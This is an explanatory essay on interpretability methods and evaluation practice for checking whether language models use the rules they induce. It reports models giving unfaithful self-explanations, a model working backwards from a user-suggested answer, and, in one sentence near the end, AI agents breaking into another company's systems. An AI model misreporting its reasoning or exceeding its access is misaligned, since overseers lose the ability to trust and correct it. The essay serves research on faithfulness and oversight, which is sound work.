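A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's activations. For the list puzzle, a researcher could write several hundred prompts whose demonstrations fit only "take the largest number" and several hundred whose demonstrations fit only "take the second item", then train the probe to tell their activations apart. If the probe sorts new prompts correctly, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups. The researcher can then apply the probe to the original puzzle, whose demonstrations fit both rules, and see which group's activations the puzzle's activations resemble.

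The probe may have learned something other than the rule. Outputs in the "largest" group are larger on average, so a probe could sort the prompts by output size. The researcher can prevent this by choosing lists that give both groups outputs of similar size.

Even if the probe detects the rule, the model may not be using that information. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, using three Gemma 3 models and 14 simple tasks, such as finding antonyms. Their probes could identify the task from activations throughout the prompt. But when they copied activations into a prompt without examples, only those from certain tokens, chiefly the colon just before the answer, reliably made the model do the task. They described the task information at other tokens as "inert".

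A researcher can also push the activations in the direction that separates the two groups and check whether the answer changes. This test needs a control, because disturbing a network can change its answer for many reasons. *Represented but misread* (2026), which applies this method to authorship and truth, compares the results with those from pushes in 50 random directions.

### Copying the rule into another prompt

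Activation patching is a stronger test. As *Test, then Route* (2026) describes it, the researcher runs the model on a donor prompt and a base prompt, copies the donor's vector for the last token at one layer into the base run, and checks whether the answer changes. Repeating this at every layer shows which layers hold the information.

For the list puzzle, the two prompts could use the same demonstration lists with different outputs.

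| | Donor prompt | Base prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | [5, 2, 4] gives 5 | [5, 2, 4] gives 2 |
| Second demonstration | [1, 3, 7] gives 7 | [1, 3, 7] gives 3 |
| Rule | Take the largest number | Take the second item |
| Test item | [4, 6, 9] | [8, 1, 5] |
| Answer without patching | 9 | 1 |

If the model answers 8 to the base prompt after the patch, the copied vector carried the rule "take the largest number", because 8 was not the answer to either prompt. If it answers 9, the vector carried the donor's answer instead. If it still answers 1, patching that layer was not enough to change the rule. One result could be an accident, so the researcher would repeat the test with many lists.

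A patch can also have a partial effect. Before a model's scores for the possible tokens become probabilities, they are raw numbers called logits. Let D be the logit for 8 minus the logit for 1. *Test, then Route* measures the effect as

R = (D after patching − D in the base run) / (D in the donor run − D in the base run).

This version needs a donor with the same test item, [8, 1, 5]. If D is −4 in the base run, 6 in the donor run and 1 after patching, R is 5/10, so the patch moved D halfway from its base value to its donor value. *Test, then Route* counts a changed answer only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability, which excludes patches that break the model.

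The original puzzle can also serve as the donor. The researcher saves the vector from the run in which the model answered 8 to [5, 8, 6] and copies it into a prompt that contains only the list [4, 1, 3]. "Take the largest number" gives 4, "take the second item" gives 1, and "take the number after the smallest" gives 3. The new list must not contain 8, or the model could get the right answer by copying the old one. This test uses the state that led to the answer in question, whereas an ordinary separating item starts a new run in which the model might follow a different rule.

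### Task vectors and function vectors

The patching test can work only if the model stores the rule in a form that it can apply to a different list. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found such representations in several open models. In one example, they gave a model demonstrations matching foods to colours, followed by a dummy query, "Plum", and saved the vector at the arrow where the answer would go. They then copied this "task vector" into a run that contained only "Corn" and an arrow. The vector couldn't contain the answer for corn, because the model computed the vector without that query.

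Across 18 tasks, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor a task vector, they reached only 10% to 20%. In one test, which closely resembles the list puzzle, the model gave the last item 95% of the time after demonstrations of "take the last item". When the researchers inserted a vector from "take the first item" demonstrations, it gave the first item 78% of the time, even though the prompt still demonstrated "take the last item".

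In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry this information. They shuffled the demonstrations' outputs so that the demonstrations no longer showed a rule. Then they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They summed the average outputs of the most influential heads to get a "function vector" for the task.

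When prompts contained no demonstrations, adding the function vector raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. These averages include only questions that the models answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can restore.

Some function vectors can even be combined by arithmetic. To get "give the capital of the last country in the list", Todd and colleagues calculated

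(copy the last item) + (give the capital of the first item) − (copy the first item).

GPT-J got 60% right with this vector and 32% with ten ordinary demonstrations. But when the task was to translate the last word into French, it got only 6% right with a vector calculated the same way, compared with 45% with demonstrations.

Both studies show that a model can compress demonstrations into a representation that a researcher can move to another prompt. But the models had already learned most of the tasks, such as antonyms and capitals, so the vector may identify which learned task to do without containing its steps. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector acts like a single representative demonstration. If so, a vector equivalent to "[2, 9, 4] gives 9" would fit both the rule "largest" and the rule "second item".

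Task vectors also transfer some rules poorly. Li and colleagues found that on two counting tasks, such as counting the fruits in a short list, task vectors restored less than half of the accuracy the models had with 32 demonstrations. The models had learned from the demonstrations, so they must have used information that the single vector didn't carry or couldn't reactivate. In *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025), vectors for one relational task became hard to tell apart as the task grew more complex. A failed patch is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a rule, especially one that requires keeping track of several items.

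### Rules that don't depend on the words

Models can rely heavily on prior knowledge in tasks about antonyms and capitals. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* by using patterns of arbitrary words. In the pattern they call ABA, the first word repeats, so after "lamp tree lamp" and "cup road cup", the continuation of "pen door" is "pen". In the ABB pattern, the second word repeats, so the answer would be "door". Llama 3 70B solved 95% of such puzzles after two examples.

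Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads. Heads in early layers mark the third word of each example by its role, meaning whether it repeats the first word or the second. Heads in the middle layers use these roles to predict the role of the missing word, and heads in later layers then find the word in the new example that has that role. The researchers patched between prompts in which the same word had different roles, to separate the role from the word itself.

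They also found that disabling the heads with the largest effects in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When they instead disabled the least influential heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the network to get the same result. The middle group largely coincided with the heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82. This is good evidence that the model uses something like an abstract rule, although the first two groups kept some information about the particular words.

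*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports heads of the first kind in small-scale replications that trained models from scratch on a rule task. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, examined the full mechanism in three smaller pretrained models. A prompt with no examples, such as "pen door", gives a model no reason to follow either pattern, and Gemma 2-2B followed ABA on 1% of such prompts and ABB on 8%. Wessel then recorded the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads on prompts with ten examples and copied them into its runs on the prompts without examples. Accuracy rose to 56% when the copied outputs came from ABA examples and 73% when they came from ABB examples.

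The donor prompts ended with the same two words, so the patch might have carried the answer. Copying only the late heads, which retrieve the answer, gave 18% for ABA. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying only the middle heads worked almost as well when the donor used entirely different words (36%) as when it used the same ones (39%), so those heads must have carried information about the rule. The effect shrank more in the other two models when the words differed, so their representations seem to be less abstract.

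Wessel could already detect the mechanism in Gemma after one example, when the model followed ABA only 17% of the time, so finding evidence of the right rule inside a model doesn't mean that the model will apply it. With more examples, the influence of individual heads grew by up to eight times. In another test, a function vector raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% when Wessel disabled the late heads. Even with the rule available, the model needed those heads to turn it into an answer.

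Wessel found the same growth when more examples were given in letter-string analogies such as "abc changes to abd". It is unknown whether the growth extends to harder rules. The ABA and ABB rules only require copying a word from a known position, while "take the largest number" requires comparing the numbers first.

### Whether the stated rule and the answer share a source

Work on function vectors gives some reason to doubt that a model represents its rule in one place, where its explanations and answers might both draw on it. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were almost unrelated when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice vector for "antonym" mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, which is part of the format of those answers.

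The researchers also found heads that represent a concept similarly across formats and languages. In each of the four models, at most four of the top 20 such heads were also among the top 20 that drove the answers. Adding the outputs of these concept heads to a new prompt had a smaller but more consistent effect than adding those of the answer-driving heads. So a model can represent a concept abstractly while relying mainly on a different representation to answer.

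*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a preliminary study from Brown University, tests the connection for induced rules. It uses the "wudsy" task. GPT-4's labels on this task agreed with its stated rules so often that Loo and colleagues suggested both had a common source. Outsiders can't examine GPT-4's activations, so the Brown experiments used a small Llama 3.1 model.

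The model labelled an object and then stated its rule. The researchers altered the labels in the examples until the model's own label flipped, then copied activations between the normal and altered runs. If one representation produced both outputs, changing it enough to flip the label should also have changed the stated rule. The researchers tested two rules, "not a circle" and "blue or a circle", and no copied activations changed both the label and the stated rule.

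They also replaced the test object with another that should get the same label. The stated rule changed meaningfully about 80% of the time, even though the examples, and so the rule to be found, stayed the same. In the last experiment, they swapped the model's label, for instance from "False" to "True", before it stated the rule, and the stated rule changed in about 90% of cases on average. If the model had been reporting a stored rule, the swap should not have changed it, so the model seems to have composed the explanation to fit the answer.

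The patching result is harder to interpret. For "not a circle", the patches that flipped the label were mostly in early layers, at the words describing the test object. They may have changed how the model judged that object without changing its rule, in which case even a model that reports its rule faithfully should have stated the same rule. The researchers also ran this experiment only once per rule.

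They suspect that the model was too small to label objects and state rules at the same time, which it did poorly in their earlier tests. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B did this better than GPT-4, so either would be a better choice for repeating the study. The study shows that a small model's stated rule can depend heavily on the answer it has just given, but it doesn't refute the idea that GPT-4's answers and stated rules have a common source.

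### Tracing the steps of an addition

Patching can locate a rule without showing how the model gets from the rule to the answer. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to reconstruct those steps. They train a replacement for parts of the network, built from "features" that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then run a prompt through this replacement and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calculates the contribution by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the weight of its connection to the later one. Researchers then remove the weakest links and interpret what remains.

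In 2025 Anthropic used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the answer ends in 5. The model combined these results to get 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. This is a correct way to add, so the description is plausible, but the tracing showed that the model had used a different method. Under Anthropic's explanation, the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training data, but learned to do addition through a separate process that didn't teach it to describe the method it uses. The failed self-reports of models trained to answer without written steps fit this account.

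Anthropic also tested the last-digit path by changing it. The same feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model completed a journal citation, where it had to work out the year from the volume number. When Anthropic replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 plus 9. This is good evidence that the model uses the path and that researchers didn't just read it into the graph.

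*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives a different account, in which three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by rotating them. The two accounts could describe different methods or the same kind of calculation at different levels of detail. Either way, a model's ability to explain the schoolbook method is poor evidence that it adds that way.

Tracing can also show that a model worked backwards from an answer. In another Anthropic example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine directly. Its written work gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that it had obtained this value by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. In an induction puzzle,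 a model that remembered the answer could work backwards to a rule in the same way.

The graphs leave out a lot. Anthropic reports many prompts for which it couldn't find a satisfactory explanation, and the published examples are ones where the method worked. As *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains, the replacement also keeps the original attention patterns fixed, so the graph can show what information a head carried but not why the head attended to one token instead of another. This could be a serious gap for the list puzzle. A model might solve it by attending to the largest number and copying it, in which case the graph would show the copying but not how the model compared the numbers.

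### Translating activations into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and interpreting a circuit can take hours. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. A researcher could give it the activations from just before the model answered "8" and ask which rule the model was using.

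Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on various tasks and tested them in settings unlike their training. The oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing benchmarks, which test whether a tool can uncover something researchers already know about a model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports problems with parts of the usual training, including an exercise in which the oracle predicts the text before or after the activations it receives. It proposes improvements such as giving the oracle activations from several layers and tokens.

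The oracle's answer is another explanation in words, and it can be plausible without being faithful. If the activations contain enough information about the demonstrations, the oracle could solve the list puzzle itself and report its own rule instead of the model's. Success on benchmarks shows that oracles can be useful, but any particular answer could still be wrong.

Patching can check the oracle's report directly. If the oracle reports "take the second item", the researcher can copy the activations it was given into a prompt containing only [4, 1, 3] and see whether the model answers 1. The researcher can also give the oracle activations from prompts with random outputs. If it confidently reports "take the largest number" for those as well, it is probably relying on which rules are common in such puzzles.

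### Models that outsiders can't open

All these methods require access to the model's activations. The website Neuronpedia displays circuit graphs for some open models, and anyone can make new ones with the free circuit-tracer software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the parameters of the models at the top of the ARC leaderboards, so outsiders can't run even a simple probe on them.

Experiments on open models can show which mechanisms are possible, but a closed model may solve the same puzzle differently. Most experiments on induced rules used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and rules simple enough to produce a one-word answer. A provider could run the patching test on its own model and publish the results. Until it does, outsiders who see the model answer "8" can test its behaviour but can't check whether the answer depended on a representation of the rule.

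## Assessing one unexplained result from start to finish

This case is fictional, and its models are unrelated to the lettered models in the earlier table. An evaluator gives models A and B 20 list puzzles. Each puzzle shows the same two demonstrations, "[2, 9, 4] gives 9" and "[1, 7, 3] gives 7", followed by a new list of three different digits. Both models reply with only a single number, the providers report no reasoning tokens, and each model gets 18 of 20 right.

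The evaluator made the lists by changing the digits in the original puzzle but unknowingly kept their order, so in every list the smallest number comes first and the largest comes second.

### From a score to a rule

At the start, either model could have found the intended rule, used a rival rule, remembered the answers or guessed. A guesser with three options per list would get at least 18 of 20 right about once in four million tries. Some puzzles leave fewer options. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* describes a ConceptARC task in which the output could plausibly only be a cyan line at the top or on the right. o3's rule missed the reason for choosing one or the other, but it would still be right about half the time. Even with two options per list, a guesser would get at least 18 right only 0.02% of the time, which rules out luck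 for both models.

To test for memory, the evaluator keeps the 20 lists and changes the demonstrations, so that [2, 9, 4] gives 2 and [1, 7, 3] gives 1. Both models now answer with the first number on 19 of the lists, so their answers depend on the demonstrations. O'Brien and colleagues used a related control in their tests of altered arithmetic. When 64 examples followed no consistent rule, Qwen2.5 14B used ordinary arithmetic in 44.5% of its answers, compared with 14.5% when the examples were consistent. Either the intended rule or a rival rule could still explain A's and B's answers.

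"Take the largest number" and "take the second item" give the same answer on every list of this kind, so more such lists would not help. The evaluator therefore writes 12 lists on which the two rules give different answers, three for each order in which the largest number isn't second.

| Order of the numbers | Example | Largest | Second item | Number after the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest, smallest, middle | [8, 1, 5] | 8 | 1 | 5 |
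| Largest, middle, smallest | [9, 4, 2] | 9 | 4 | no answer |
| Smallest, middle, largest | [3, 4, 6] | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Middle, smallest, largest | [3, 2, 5] | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Model B gets 11 of the 12 right. Model A gets one right. That score alone looks like unlucky guessing, since random picks produce a score that low about 5% of the time. But A chose the second item in all 11 of its wrong answers, and a random guesser would choose it that often only about once in 21,000 tries.

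Wrong answers can reveal rules in harder puzzles too. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a correct program for an ARC task and a wrong answer from a person or another model. The language model proposed small edits to the program, and the researchers kept only the edited programs that reproduced the wrong answer exactly. After setting aside errors that looked like slips, they found programs that reproduced 49% of the people's errors and 51% to 63% of those from two open-weight models, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

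The most common kind of error was much like model A's, in that the solver applied the right operation to the wrong feature. In one task, the solver had to colour the least common shape red. A program that picked the rightmost shape reproduced the most frequent wrong answer, and it fitted the first two demonstrations but not the third. LeGris and colleagues don't claim that their programs show how a solver arrived at its rule, and typically two different programs explained the same error. The lists have the same problem on a smaller scale, since an answer of 4 to [3, 4, 6] fits both rival rules in the table. Eleven answers together narrow down the rule much more, because "take the number after the smallest" could account for at most three of them.

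Model A is therefore using a rival rule, or something that behaves just like one. Model B behaves as if it follows the intended rule, although a rule that differed from the intended one on one list in ten would still give the same answers on all 12 random lists 28% of the time.

In a separate conversation, the evaluator asks each model for its rule. A's stated rule is "take the second number" and B's is "take the largest". Each rule predicts 11 of its model's 12 answers, but A's explanation is better supported because the answers it predicts are mistakes.

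### Right answers with the wrong explanation

Model C also got 18 of the original 20 items right. It got 11 of the 12 separating items right, and its stated rule is "take the second number".

| Result | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles right | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Separating items right | 1 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Stated rule | Take the second number | Take the largest | Take the second number |
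| Answers the stated rule predicts | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

The evaluator can credit C with the ability to pick the largest number from lists like these, because that claim is only about its answers, which would be just as correct if C had refused to explain them. C's explanation is a separate claim, that a certain rule produces those answers. If C had used that rule, it would have answered 1 to [8, 1, 5], but it answered 8. It would be a mistake to excuse the explanation by assuming that C "must have meant" the largest number, because that credits C with a rule the evaluator supplied.

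Real models have shown a similar split. *MIRAGE* (2024) tested older models on both stating a rule and applying it to a new case, and concluded that most of their correct answers didn't depend on finding a correct rule. To test the objection that answers are easier to guess than rules, the researchers changed one example so that it broke the rule. They found comparable results for the two tasks and took this as evidence that answering was no easier than stating the rule.

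C may have worked out one rule to answer the lists and another when the evaluator asked. Or it may have no short rule to report. Loo and colleagues raise this possibility for the "wudsy" task, where a model could compute a complicated function that gives nearly the right labels without using anything like "and", "or" or "not".

How much a bad explanation should count against the ability depends on the task. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, describing the rule correlated more strongly with playing well on tasks about attributes (0.72) than across all tasks. Where the two usually go together, a wrong explanation is a reason to test the ability further, which the evaluator has already done for C.

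### What a transparent answer would need

The weakest form of transparency is a stated rule. It takes one question to get, and all three models provide it, including C.

A rule precise enough to run as a program is better. "Take the largest" is ambiguous for [−9, 2, 4], where it could mean 4 or, if size ignores the minus sign, −9. Writing the rule as a program forces a choice. But a wrong explanation can also be precise enough to run, as C's rule is.

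The next requirement is that the rule correctly predicts the model's answers on new items, including its errors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, developed a general version of this test. A second model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer and a related question. It predicts how the first model will answer the related question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

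(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Suppose the predictor expects "take the largest" unless an explanation suggests otherwise. With model A's explanation, the predictor's accuracy on the 12 separating items rises from 1/12 to 11/12, so the explanation scores 10/11, or 0.91. With C's, accuracy falls from 11/12 to 1/12, for a score of −10. B's explanation scores zero because it gave the predictor no new information, not because anything is wrong with it. A list such as [−9, 2, 4] would test it better, because predictors are likely to disagree about the answer. Mayne and colleagues warn that the score becomes unstable when accuracy without the explanation is already high, and C's −10 is an extreme example.

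Researchers tested 18 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease. The models' explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This is evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions, though none of the questions involved inferring a rule from examples.

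Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave the reason as a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. A reader of the first explanation would have predicted that it would not swerve, just as a reader of C's explanation would predict 1 for [8, 1, 5].

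Patching gives the strongest evidence. For model A, that would mean replacing its representation of "second item" with one of "largest" and seeing its answer to [8, 1, 5] change from 1 to 8.

| Evidence | User | Outside evaluator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rule precise enough to run | Yes, with some programming | Yes | Yes |
| Correct predictions on new items | On a few items | Yes | Yes |
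| Changing the rule changes the answer | Only on open-weight models | On open-weight models, or by arrangement | Yes |

The last row depends on what the developer allows. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. Users and outside researchers have black-box access, so they can only send inputs and read outputs. Trusted auditors get partial (grey-box) access, and the developer's own teams have full (white-box) access.

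*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting evaluators run some internal tests through a controlled interface, without giving them the model's parameters. This might let outsiders run the patching test on a closed model. Time is also a constraint. For example, two outside organisations had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

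The labels for access are imprecise. Charnock and colleagues say that black-box access sometimes includes the chain of thought, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists it under grey-box access. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone whether anyone saw the model's reasoning.

### When tested reliability is enough

Suppose a user types "Ada Lovelace" and "A. Lovelace" into a spreadsheet and asks a model to shorten ten more names the same way. The user can read all ten results and correct any mistakes, so it hardly matters how the model produced them. With 100,000 names, the user won't read every result. They then need either a rule or a lot of testing to know what happens to "Ludwig van Beethoven" or to someone with only one name.

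Some philosophers think testing can be enough. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, even if nobody can show how it works. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, discusses a dispute between Baron, who holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have good inductive evidence for it, and Fan, who thinks the system's opacity rules this out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

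Durán requires more than a high score before he considers a system reliable. He discusses a network that classified people in ID photos as criminals or non-criminals with a measured accuracy of about 95%. When its makers retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was genuine. Durán still considers the system unreliable, because its makers had no justification for judging from facial traits alone that someone is a criminal. For him, reliability also depends on sound methods and expert scrutiny, and a reliable algorithm must tend to be right across an appropriate range of cases. Model A scored 18 out of 20 but does not meet that last condition.

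The verdict can depend on the range of lists chosen. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that people can reach different conclusions about reliability by assessing it at different levels. Model A is right 90% of the time on the original lists and 8% of the time on the separating items. If the 90% holds wherever the largest number is second, A would be right about 36% of the time on lists in random order. An evaluator has to know which lists the model will be given before any of these figures is useful.

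In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) accept much of reliabilism but argue that an assessment of reliability must consider the people using the system and the ethical stakes. They say an assessment meant to guide action must also rest on a justification available to the person acting, which usually requires institutions to divide the work of checking.

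O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make a stronger demand in *Suspicious Minds*, which they wrote after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's computer systems. They argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not make AI less scrutable. Reliability figures don't fully meet this demand, because knowing that a model is right 95% of the time doesn't help someone contest its rejection of their application. An explanation like C's would be worse than none, because the applicant would dispute a reason that had nothing to do with the rejection.

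ARC Prize can score a grid without an explanation, and a scientist can use a reliable prediction without one. Even when an explanation is available, it may not show how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this is true even of a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model. For example, Model A's rule predicts the correct answers on the original lists and accurately describes the model's behaviour there, but it isn't the designer's rule. Only evidence from outside those lists could reveal the difference.

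Tested reliability is therefore enough when the tests cover the cases people will use the model for and someone can correct its errors. If people will use the model on unfamiliar cases, they need a rule that has correctly predicted its answers, and those affected by its decisions also have a claim to such a rule.

### What to report

ARC Prize warns that many published scores cannot be compared because prompting and the choice of test items differ. Its testing policy covers several of the points below, but not separating items or stated rules.

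- The full prompt, including the answer format and any tools. On ConceptARC, Claude Sonnet 4's score rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if graders accept correct grids in the wrong format.
- The reasoning setting, with token counts where available. LeGris and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B solved 25% of ARC tasks at low effort and 72% at high effort, and that simpler programs reproduced its errors at low effort. ARC Prize also says which settings it left out and why.
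- The number of attempts per item, and whether the score is from a single run, an average or the best of several.
- Every model tried, including those that did badly.
- The guess rate, and whether the evaluator counted the options or tested the model without useful demonstrations.
- The separating items, the rival rules they test and the model's actual answers. With only "1 of 12", readers could mistake model A for a guesser.
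- The stated rules in the model's own words, when the evaluator asked for them, and how many new answers each one predicted.
- Access to reasoning traces: full, summarised or none. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) points out that users tend to see only a sanitised summary. For models A, B and C, the entry would say that they wrote no reasoning at all.
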